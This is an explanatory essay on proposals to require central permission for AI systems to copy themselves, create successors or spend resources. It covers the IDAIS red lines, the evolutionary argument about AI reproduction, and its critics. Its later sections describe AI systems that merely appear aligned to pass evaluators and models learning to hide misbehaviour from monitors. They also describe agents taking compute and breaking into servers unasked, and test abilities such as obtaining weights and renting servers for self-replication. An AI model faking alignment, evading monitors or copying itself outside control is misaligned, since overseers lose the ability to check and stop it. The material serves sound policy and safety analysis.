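# Requiring central permission for AI systems to copy themselves, create new systems and spend resources

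## What it means to require permission for copying, creating and spending

A proposed central permission rule would require an AI system, or the people who run it, to get authorisation from a recognised body before the system starts another copy of itself, builds a new system, or uses more than an agreed amount of computing power or money. Supporters want this mainly because software can multiply faster than people can notice and respond, and because a large number of copies may be much harder to switch off than a single system. Critics answer that whoever grants permission would hold a great deal of power, and that the rule would take choices away from users and developers, and perhaps from AI systems too, if their interests turn out to count.

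### Weights, instances, agents and compute

A trained AI model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its work well. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance, and many instances can run at once from the same weights. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. An agent can start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

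Rough arithmetic shows that copying a model takes far fewer resources than training one. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is a 140-gigabyte file, which a network link carrying ten gigabits a second can move in just under two minutes. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the finished model takes only about two FLOP per weight for each token. In theory, the amount of compute used to train the model once could therefore generate about 45 trillion tokens, enough to keep about 28,000 instances writing at 50 tokens a second for a year. Hardware is less efficient at generating text than at training, so the actual number is lower, though probably still in the thousands.

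A copy of an AI system has the same skills and faults as the original, and it is ready as soon as there is a machine to run it on. People can't be copied this way. A hospital that wants a second surgeon as good as its first has to wait for someone to grow up and train, and that surgeon will have her own habits and opinions. Somebody has to pay for the machine that runs the copy, so spending belongs in the same rule as copying.

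### The three gated acts

"Copying", "creating" and "spending" are everyday words, and each covers several acts that a rule may have to treat differently.

1. Copying means starting another instance, duplicating the weights, or moving the weights to other hardware.
2. Creating means starting a sub-agent, making a fine-tuned variant (an existing model that someone has trained a little further on new examples), or helping to design or train a successor, which is a new model.
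3. Spending means using compute or paying out money, whatever the purpose.

The acts that count as "copying" carry very different risks. The operator can stop an extra instance that runs on its own servers. A duplicate of the weights can be used to start more instances, so the operator has to keep track of it. Once the weights are on hardware that someone else controls, shutting down all of the operator's own machines won't stop the model from running. A single standard for all three cases will be too strict for extra instances or too lax for weights outside the operator's control.

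The categories also overlap. Many sub-agents are instances of the same model with different instructions, so starting one is copying and creating at once. Both acts use compute, so a tight enough limit on spending would restrain them even without a separate rule about copies. This overlap is useful because a copy that evades a rule about copying still needs compute to run.

### Permission, ban, registration and liability

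A permission regime is a rule that forbids a class of acts unless an authority has approved them beforehand. This authority, or permission-giver, may be a company, a state agency, an international body or a combination of these.

Under a ban, unlike a permission requirement, no one can authorise the act. Under a duty to register, the developer must notify the authority but does not need its approval. Under liability, the developer need not tell anyone, and a court decides afterwards who pays for any harm. Driving law uses all four approaches: a driving licence is a permission, a number plate is a registration, damages after a collision are a form of liability, and drunk driving is banned.

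Liability leaves harmless acts alone, and firms that expect to pay for damage will take some care to avoid it, but it acts late. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for registering AI agents and tying each to a legally responsible person, and complains that courts answer questions about agents slowly and in retrospect. One of its examples is the suit that the State of California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face in July. The filing came four months after that attack, and a judgment would come later still. Deterrence also needs a solvent defendant whom a court can find, and there may not be one when a model's weights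 are running on a stranger's hardware.

A company's internal approval process is harder to tell apart from a permission regime, because in both an engineer or an agent must ask before acting. But the company can change its own rule, so the process is in effect a permission regime for its staff and AI systems, not for the company itself. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives the example of OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company undertakes to halt further development of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule binds OpenAI's engineers, but it binds OpenAI only for as long as the company keeps it. The civil-society signatories of AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) object that today "the companies set, measure, and judge their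 own limits". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.)

### Who asks, who answers, and what silence means

The duty to ask permission can fall on the AI system, the user or the developer. Placing it on the system is technically simple because an agent can pause and send a request, but this works only as long as the system obeys, and disobedience is one of the things the rule is meant to guard against. Users know their task but usually very little about the model, and developers cannot know what every customer is doing with the model they built. Courts can fine people and companies but not software, so the legal duty has to rest on the user or developer even if the software sends the request. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised to act,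 but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the authority behind it was valid.

"Central" permission is best understood as a position on a scale of who decides, which runs from the user to the company, then a national agency, then an international body. The user can answer in seconds and with full knowledge of the task, but she also has every reason to say yes. Each step away from her makes the decision slower and less informed, but also less dependent on the person who gains from the act.

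A central authority can approve each act separately or approve a class of acts in advance. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". Under that definition, a rule requiring approval for every action would rule out agents altogether. A class permission instead covers every act of a described kind, such as running up to 1,000 instances of a given model in two named data centres until the end of the year. The class needs to be narrow enough to exclude some acts, but broad enough that people don't have to keep applying for new approvals.

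Finally, whoever grants permission may not answer a request. If silence counts as refusal, a busy or understaffed office halts legitimate work. If it counts as consent, anyone could get a bad request through by submitting it among thousands of harmless ones and waiting. The default should probably depend on whether anyone can undo the act. Silence should count as refusal for a request to copy weights outside the organization, because nobody can reliably recall them afterwards. Treating silence as consent after a short wait risks very little when the request is for one more sub-agent with a small budget.

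### Four test cases

*A cloud service starts 1,000 instances at a busy hour.* Read literally, the definition of copying covers every instance, and an official who spent one minute on each request would need nearly 17 hours, too long to meet the demand. This case is harmless because the instances run on hardware the operator controls, up to a number that somebody fixed in advance. A class permission can specify both conditions. Confining the rule to copies that an AI system starts on its own initiative would exempt this case, since an ordinary scheduling program counts the waiting customers and the model plays no part. But if the company later put an agent in charge of its servers, the same 1,000 instances on the same machines would count as self-copying. A rule about duplicating the weights would also cover them, because each new server normally loads its own copy of the file.

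Suppose a user asks an agent to find suppliers for five machine parts, and it starts a sub-agent for each part. She approved the task but may not know that sub-agents exist, so it is unclear whether she approved creating them. Blycha and colleagues count an agent that another agent has created, including a copy of itself, as a separate AI agent, and they also count the group acting together as one. Under that definition, the rules apply to the original agent, each sub-agent and the group.

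Five sub-agents are no cause for worry, but a limit of five per agent would be a bad rule. If every sub-agent starts five more, the fifth generation has 5⁵ = 3,125 members and no agent has exceeded its limit. Either a limit on the total number of the first agent's descendants or a shared budget would fix this. If the user allows the first agent 20 euros and every sub-agent has to draw on that sum, the agents together can't spend more than 20 euros, however many generations there are. The user's approval of the budget can then reasonably count as approval of the sub-agents. The user would have to decide separately on any request to go over the budget or to keep running after the task is finished.

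Suppose a hobbyist takes an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, and fine-tunes it at home on old recipes. She has copied the weights, created a variant and spent some electricity, so she has done all three things that would need permission, without endangering anybody. The permission-giver would not know, because the work never leaves her house.

A threshold is the obvious way to exempt her, but one based on compute would also exempt somebody who used equally little compute to strip the safety training out of a far more capable model. A threshold based on what the model can do would target the risk better. It would also shift most of the burden back to the developer, who has to decide whether to publish the weights at all. Once the weights are public, dishonest users can skip asking for permission, and for honest users asking is largely a formality.

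Models routinely write training code for engineers at AI companies. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that Anthropic said its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that its engineers were producing around eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The article adds that fully autonomous self-improvement has not happened. A model that writes training code is helping to create a successor at a human's request. Requiring outside permission for each piece of code would bring the company to a standstill, because even correcting a typing error would need approval.

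The training run is a better point at which to require permission. It uses a great deal of compute, it begins on a particular day, and a particular person can sign for it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommend that developers have tools to detect unauthorised training runs and other serious misuse of compute by their internal agents, and they list compute limits on experiments among the possible tools. But a signature provides little protection if the person signing does not understand what the code does. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, not merely to have them on record. An engineer who must review eight times as much code in the same time can give each line only an eighth of the attention. Proposals for a waiting period before a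 model may help build its successor are partly meant to restore some of that review time.

Given these cases, a sensible rule would require a separate decision for each transfer of weights off the operator's hardware and each new large training run. It would permit instances and sub-agents by class, with limits on where they run, how many there are and their budget, and it would exempt small-scale fine-tuning below some level of capability. The word "itself" causes the most trouble throughout, because the way a company arranges its servers determines whether a system copied itself or somebody's software copied it, but has little effect on the danger.

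### The Beijing red line

The idea grew out of a concern with shutting AI systems down. The Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites as a precedent, included a duty to terminate any system over which people could no longer ensure meaningful control. In October 2023 the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The first meeting's statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The statement recommended red lines whose crossing would require the immediate termination of a system, "including all copies". The concern about copies was that a shutdown might miss them.

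The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, took part. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". The first red line in the agreed text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is that an AI system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement applies this to both exact copies and "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

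The words "able to" limit what a system can do, so an agent with access to its own weights and a rented server could breach the line without making a copy. The organisers also describe it as a prohibition on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. "Human approval" doesn't specify who must approve. Either a state agency or the user who set the supplier-hunting agent to work would qualify, so the line requires permission but not central permission. "And assistance" goes further than most permission regimes because a person would have to help with the copying as well as agree to it. The five sub-agents would fail that test even if the user had approved each by name.

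"Similar or greater abilities" compares the new system with the one that created it. A weak model that copies itself therefore crosses the red line, while a very powerful model that builds something noticeably weaker but still dangerous may not. The hobbyist and the engineer both appear to comply, because a human approves and assists in each case. The red lines do not mention spending, though a separate one prohibits actions that "unduly increase its power and influence". The signatories also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, and said developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines.

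The clearest later endorsement came from the same series of meetings. The Venice meeting of September 2024 focused on how to enforce the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the participants wrote that developers must demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. They suggested that, for models above an early-warning threshold, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) before further training or deployment. This is much closer to a central permission regime than anything in the Beijing text. However, Bengio and Zhang signed both statements, according to the organisers' list in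 *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, so the Venice statement is not independent support.

People outside that group have adopted looser versions of the line. Clymer and colleagues, writing after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, took it as their starting point and noted that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as one example a prohibition on systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This version does not require human assistance, and it allows insignificant improvements. The campaign also states that it does not focus on endorsing any specific line, so its 300 or more prominent supporters did not endorse this one by joining, though many of them had done so separately, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*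 reported.

By 2026 attention had partly moved elsewhere. The fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, produced a declaration that seems to be mainly about cyberattacks and biological misuse, with a wider warning about loss of control (Tsinghua University, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called at the Human Rights Council for international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. Their appeal covers improvement, as the Beijing red line did, but not copying.

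Some philosophers would limit the reproduction of digital minds because rapid population growth could harm everyone else. The most sweeping demand for control over copying came in April 2026, from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher writing in PNAS. They recommended that the reproduction of AI systems stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*.

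## The evolutionary argument for central control of AI reproduction

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published the paper behind that demand, "Evolvable AI", on 20 April 2026. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist known for his work on the major transitions in evolution, and Steels founded an AI laboratory at the VUB, a university in Brussels. Their argument is about how populations change. Wherever things reproduce with small differences, and some of those differences affect how many offspring each one leaves, the good reproducers become common and the poor ones rare. The argument doesn't require any machine to want power, or to want anything.

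1. AI systems are gaining what a population needs in order to evolve: replication, heredity, variation and selection.
2. Selection favours the variants that reproduce most, whatever their makers wanted.
3. AI systems and people draw on the same resources, so a successful replicator will eventually take what people need.
4. Any control over reproduction that falls short of perfect selects for variants that can escape it.
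5. Therefore reproduction must stay under central human control, and that control must be absolute and complete.

Most of the published dispute is about how close AI is to evolving in this sense. But the demand for perfect control depends almost entirely on the claim about escape, which the paper's main critic largely accepts.

### What a population needs in order to evolve

The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reproduces the paper's abstract, which defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. AI systems already loosely meet the minimal conditions for evolution. Copying the weights is replication, and it is more faithful than any replication in biology. A fine-tuned variant keeps most of what its parent learned, so there is heredity with some variation. An agent can also inherit instructions, tools and notes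 from the agent that started it. Selection occurs when companies run popular models on thousands of machines and retire unpopular ones. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that every new model increases the variation available to selection.

By this standard, bicycles evolve too, since manufacturers copy good designs with small changes and drop the ones nobody buys. Nobody worries about this, because bicycles can't build more bicycles themselves and the owners of the factories that make them can stop. So the minimal conditions for evolution aren't alarming on their own, and the danger depends largely on who does the copying and who chooses what to copy.

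Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had argued three years earlier that people could lose that choice through ordinary competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he wrote that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that paper, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense, without implying a motive. An AI that helps engineers build a cleverer but less intelligible successor is selfish in this sense, even if the engineers are pleased with it.

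Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other firms will copy it. This can happen without anyone wanting a law-breaking AI. In *Introduction to ML Safety*, Hendrycks (2024) calls the heredity in this process "retention", meaning that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones, even when a company does the copying.

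Yet the remedies in the abstract of his 2023 paper are careful design of agents' motives, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation. None of these amounts to central permission for each copy. The claim that selection favours selfishness supports such a requirement only if weaker controls would fail because selection also favours systems that evade them.

### Breeders and ecosystems

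Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings. In a breeder setting, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem setting, selection arises from an open environment and nobody controls it.

Breeding has been useful to programmers since the 1960s, when they began using genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best, vary them and repeat. Developers now improve prompts and whole models in much the same way. The usual example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody specifies what the programs should be good at. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, writes that such simulations produced selfish replicators, parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. The PNAS paper concludes that selfish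 replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation, even in very simple systems", a line that NeuroLogica Blog's *Evolving AI* (2026) quotes.

Tierra's programs were far simpler than any language model, so a system doesn't need high intelligence to cause this kind of trouble. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three authors make the same point with the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates its mammalian hosts. They therefore think evolvable AI could be dangerous well before AI matches people in every ability.

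They also think that some current research is moving towards the ecosystem setting. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, tests that version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it does something new and useful. The process also improves the agents' ability to write better agents. But as Boudry points out, researchers chose the tests, so human criteria still determine which agents have offspring. He seems right that this is breeding, but it is automated, and the last decision a person has to make is to start the experiment. A permission rule would have to apply at that point. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and the ecosystem setting until it has measurable thresholds.

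The claim about shared resources applies to the ecosystem setting, where a lineage depends on electricity, chips and money that people also use. According to HUN-REN's summary of the paper, an efficient replicator will "sooner or later" divert resources vital to human survival. The direction of this claim is plausible, but its timing is very vague. A lineage has to find machines to run on before it can deprive anyone of anything important, and the owners may notice when those machines stop doing their usual work. The early damage would probably be stolen computing time and unpaid bills.

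### Why breeding for intelligence might undo control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even if breeding AI is safer than letting it evolve in an ecosystem, it may not stay safe. Farmers selected cattle for milk yield, which doesn't help a cow work out how to open a gate, and thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals easier to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which also helps a system recognise a test, mislead an inspector or find an unprotected server. Each successful round of breeding could therefore leave developers slightly less able to control the next. In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that this kind of selection is "closing the very gap that enables human control".

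Boudry answers that programmers have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This is a good reply to the claim that ability brings a desire to dominate. It is a weaker reply to the PNAS paper, because a chess program can only output moves. Developers select agents for their ability to write code, use accounts and work around obstacles, and an escaping system would need exactly those skills.

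The livestock comparison also has problems. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that domestic species are those under human control, and finds that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from non-domestic populations. If the word is that unclear for dogs and wheat, calling AI "domesticated" won't settle whether anyone controls it.

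The authors also expect AI to evolve faster than animals do. A blacksmith's children don't inherit his strong arms, but a copy of an agent can inherit whatever the agent has learned. An AI system could also design improvements deliberately, whereas bacteria depend on chance mutations. Hendrycks points out that the number of generations matters more than the number of years, and suggests that several AI generations could fit into a few minutes.

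How quickly selection would shape AI systems depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation and put it at three months to a year. In their illustrative simulations, a population took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to settle near the behaviour that selection favoured. That is roughly four to fifteen days if a generation lasts ten minutes, and 300 to 1,100 years if it lasts six months. Prompts, notes and agent code can change in minutes, so evolution at that level could quickly become hard to control, although it can only bring out abilities that the weights already support. New frontier weights take months and a great deal of compute to train, and on that timescale natural selection looks much less urgent than developers' deliberate choices.

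### How much does a leak matter?

The hardest claim in the argument is that imperfect control is self-defeating. Antibiotics kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and pesticides do the same with insects. The authors, as quoted by Boudry, expect any control on AI reproduction to work this way "unless 100% efficient". This combines a claim about growth with a claim about selection, and it helps to consider growth first.

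Suppose the number of authorised systems stays constant at 1,000. One unauthorised copy escapes, and its lineage doubles every five days. After *t* days the lineage has 2^(*t*/5) members, so it outnumbers the authorised systems after 5 × log₂ 1,000, or about 50 days.

Suppose there are a million authorised systems, and copies outside the gate double every five days. If the gate lets out one system in 1,000, the outside population starts at 1,000 and outnumbers the authorised systems after about 50 days. If the gate is a thousand times tighter and lets out one in a million, the outside population starts at one and takes about 100 days, only 50 days longer. In general, halving the fraction that escapes adds one doubling time to the delay.

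Genetic engineers face a similar problem with modified microbes. The review *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* cites US National Institutes of Health guidance that an escape rate below one in 100 million cells is acceptable, but warns that this may not be low enough as people use such organisms on a larger scale. At that rate our lineage would need about 133 days.

The calculation somewhat understates the value of tight gates, because it assumes that something gets out. Suppose an operator has few systems and a loose gate that leaks about once a month. A gate a thousand times tighter would leak about once in 83 years. This very large gain disappears only when there are so many systems that some escape is practically certain. Harvard Gazette's *Containment buys time but…* (2006) reports a related point from epidemiologists, that containing a pandemic influenza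 strain at its source would probably delay the pandemic without preventing it, because conditions that make one introduction likely make several likely.

The calculation so far assumes that nobody removes the escaped copies. The lineage grows at a rate of ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a day, so removing more than about 14% of the copies a day ends the growth. (With a single sweep each day, 13% is enough.) Removing 10% a day only slows the growth: the lineage doubles every 18 days and goes from one copy to 1,000 in about 179 days. Removing 20% a day shrinks 1,000 copies to one in about 113 days. The threshold doesn't depend on how many copies escaped, so if growth is the only concern, control doesn't have to be perfect, because quick removal can make up for some escapes.

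The claim about selection is meant to rule out this alternative. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary copies and one variant that hides better. Each day, investigators clear 20% of the ordinary copies but only 5% of the variant's line. The total falls for six weeks, to a low of about 117 on day 44, and the investigators would reasonably think they were winning. But by then the variant's line makes up about two-fifths of the remaining copies, and it alone passes 1,000 around day 78.

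This is a small-scale version of antibiotic resistance, and it shows that the danger is real. But it depends on a variant that hides better. Bacteria mutate spontaneously, whereas a copied file of weights is normally identical to the original. Variation appears when agents rewrite their own instructions or when people fine-tune the weights. If escaped copies couldn't change, they couldn't adapt to avoid detection. Investigators can also learn how the variant hides, and may then be able to raise that 5%.

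However, several assumptions favour the investigators. Clearing a fixed percentage of copies each day requires their capacity to grow with the lineage, and it requires permission to remove copies from other people's machines, including machines abroad. The five-day doubling time is invented, and if the lineage doubled every day, a daily sweep would have to find half of all the copies. On the other hand, any real lineage would grow more slowly as it ran out of machines to use, and a lineage of 1,000 copies is not dangerous in itself.

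This suggests that the demand for perfect control is too strong where an authority can find and remove copies faster than they multiply, and can limit how they vary. The demand is much more reasonable where the authority can't reach the machines, because it can't remove copies there and prevention is the only protection.

Whether the control must be central is less clear. The Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium's press release, KVAB (2026), words the same demand as "strict and complete" human control of agents' self-replication, without the word "centralised". The evolutionary argument mainly supports covering every country and company, because a lineage could start in any one that is badly guarded. Ten separate authorities would therefore protect little better than the weakest of them. A single authority could fix that, but so might ten with the same standards and a shared lineage record, which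 lists the system each copy came from.

### Boudry's objection and the authors' reply

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has been the paper's most persistent critic. He and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue in the abstract, printed in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed from above by intelligent agents. A process can meet the textbook definition of natural selection and still produce docile creatures if the people doing the selecting want docility. PNAS published Boudry's letter about evolvable AI, "Domesticated, not feral", in July 2026. In *What Does AI Want?*, he describes the letter as a condensed version of his essay on the brooms.

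Boudry argues that companies, regulators and customers currently put strong pressure on AI systems to be helpful and obedient, and that some systems are helpful to the point of being annoying. The PNAS paper objects that he takes central control for granted. When anyone can copy and modify open-weight models, many people with different aims do the selecting, and the result is more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. No central authority planned medieval crops or dog breeds, and breeders' varied tastes make it less likely that all the breeds will turn out alike. If criminals breed a model to evade filters, he argues, the harm comes from the criminals, much as the harm of an addictive cigarette comes from the tobacco company.

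The comparison with cigarettes is fair about who is to blame. It changes little for a body that grants permission, because a model bred to evade filters will evade them no matter who bred it. It matters more for forecasting, since a model that spreads only because a criminal keeps copying it will stop spreading when the criminal loses interest or goes to prison.

Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, that attempts to eradicate them would select for hardier strains, and that such systems will plausibly appear at some point. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he denies that feral AI is close or that it would be the end of the world. He argues that computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that obedient AI systems could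 hunt down the feral ones. He admits one exception, since humans drove several large animals to extinction. There the more intelligent species won, which is what worries people about AI. He replies that feral AI would have to compete with obedient AI as well as with people.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend the claim that breeding can go wrong. They argue that evaluators of complex systems can judge only the "phenotype", meaning outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks. A thousand instances each doing 100 tasks a day would then produce that fault about once a day. Boudry responds that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what was inside the dog. That is true, but a breeder who misjudged a puppy had one bad dog,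 whereas a model's faults are present in every instance of it.

They also argue that the threat is nearer than Boudry thinks, citing tests in which models copied themselves. Their other argument is precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" to prevent it. Since the range of expert opinion on AI's effects includes the collapse of society, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome in that range.

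Boudry objects that people who invoke precaution count the risks of a technology but overlook the harm of going without it. His examples are nuclear power, which would have replaced deadly coal smoke, and Golden Rice, a modified crop meant to prevent blindness from vitamin A deficiency. He accepts that a narrower principle may apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks, so the two sides are closer than their tone suggests. The Rio principle's words "cost-effective" are also a problem for the authors' conclusion. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would cost very little, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to release one. Absolute control over every copy of every system could cost a great deal, and anyone relying on the Rio principle still has to work out how much.

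The authors and Boudry also disagree about deception. The authors think that deceptive systems could gain leverage over people and use it to obtain the means of replicating. Boudry thinks that language models only produce text that looks deceptive. He says that deception helps organisms reproduce, whereas a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be broadly right today, but a permission regime could change it. If an authority approves copies based on tests, only variants that pass get copied, so seeming safe would help a variant propagate.

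### A model of selection under human control

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's Sloan School of Management examined this possibility in a mathematical model dated 18 November 2026. In their model, aligned AI instances spend a fraction *c* of their resources on helping people, while self-directed instances spend all of theirs on replicating themselves. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a shock, which occurs with probability *p* in each generation, hits them all at once. People then restore aligned instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people tell the two apart.

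Helping people is costly in normal times, but it works as insurance, because people are more likely to rescue the systems that helped them. If people offer rescue but no other reward, selection favours an aligned share of behaviour equal to

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

kept between 0 and 1, where *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. With a 2% chance of a shock and a 5% cost of helping, perfect accuracy and no self-repair, the share is 40%. It falls to zero if people's accuracy drops below about 78%. Even with perfect accuracy, it falls to zero once the lineage can do about 41% as much restoring as people can. So dependence on people can favour good behaviour, but only while people can recognise it and the dependence lasts. Total dependence also limits the damage from competition over resources. In the model, a lineage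 that can't recover without people can't drive the human population to zero.

To model human control over replication, Lo and Zhao leave out the shocks and add a penalty. Every instance that evaluators judge to be self-directed loses a fraction π of its offspring, and the evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. There are four heritable types. The self-directed type replicates without trying to avoid the penalty. The compliant type loses 10% of its growth by actually helping people. The display type loses 15% by appearing aligned without being so, and the escape type loses 20% by replicating outside human control. The last two avoid the penalty completely. The table gives each type's growth in one generation, as a percentage of growth without these losses or the penalty.

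| Type | Weak penalty (π = 0.1) | Medium penalty (π = 0.3) | Severe penalty (π = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 91% (fastest) | 73% | 19% |
| Compliant | 89.1% | 87.3% (fastest) | 81.9% |
| Display | 85% | 85% | 85% (fastest) |
| Escape | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The compliant type wins only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A lower penalty makes it advantageous to ignore people. A higher penalty also hurts the compliant type, because evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake but never penalise the display type. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment with a similar result, in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning and, under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it.

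A permission-giver that refuses reproduction outright to any system that fails evaluation imposes a penalty of 1, well outside that range. On the model's numbers, this would select for systems that only appear aligned. Preventing every escape wouldn't help, because the display type reproduces with permission. Even absolute control over copying can therefore favour the wrong systems if evaluation is poor. If evaluators were wrong less than about 5.6% of the time, selection would favour compliance even under outright refusal. If the error rate stayed at 10%, selection would favour compliance if faking and escaping each reduced growth by more than 19%.

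The direction of the effect is more credible than these numerical thresholds, which come from invented parameters. Lo and Zhao call the thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model also treats instances in a lineage as acting independently and leaves out much of how companies and governments choose which systems to run.

The gains may not last once the control ends, either. If people then support all systems alike, and helping people still reduces a system's growth by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its former value within 50 generations. That is about 25 years by Lo and Zhao's definition of a generation, which gives people some time to notice. A temporary permission regime would need to give systems that help people an advantage that outlasts it, such as better access to repairs, hardware or money.

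## What tests and incidents show about copying without permission

The argument about escaped lineages assumes that an AI system can get onto a new machine, start working there and then do it again. A permission rule for copying forbids something that doesn't happen if no system can do this, and a duty to ask isn't enough if systems can do it in spite of the people running them. By early December 2026 researchers had shown this kind of copying only on machines they had prepared, with models they had told to copy. Outside such tests, agents have taken computing power and broken into servers without anyone asking them to, but in the two main incidents, as reported, no model copied its own weights.

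### The 2025 baseline

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built *RepliBench* to test the separate abilities involved in self-copying. Its 65 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or compute, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there out of human control. AISI ran the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

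The best of seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI used the hardest version of each. The measure, pass@10, counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds, so a score of 50% can mean that a model succeeds in only about 7% of its attempts. That may be enough for a program that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one dealing with a bank that closes the account after the first failure.

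The models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at passing an identity check, which required them to produce a fake identity document and a matching selfie. This was one of the few barriers that stopped them in 2025, although AISI expected better image generators to change that soon. An identity check is already a small permission system for spending, because someone must approve applicants before they can get an account.

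AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they were weak at the later stages and would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four stages, each with a 60% chance of success and no second tries, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time.

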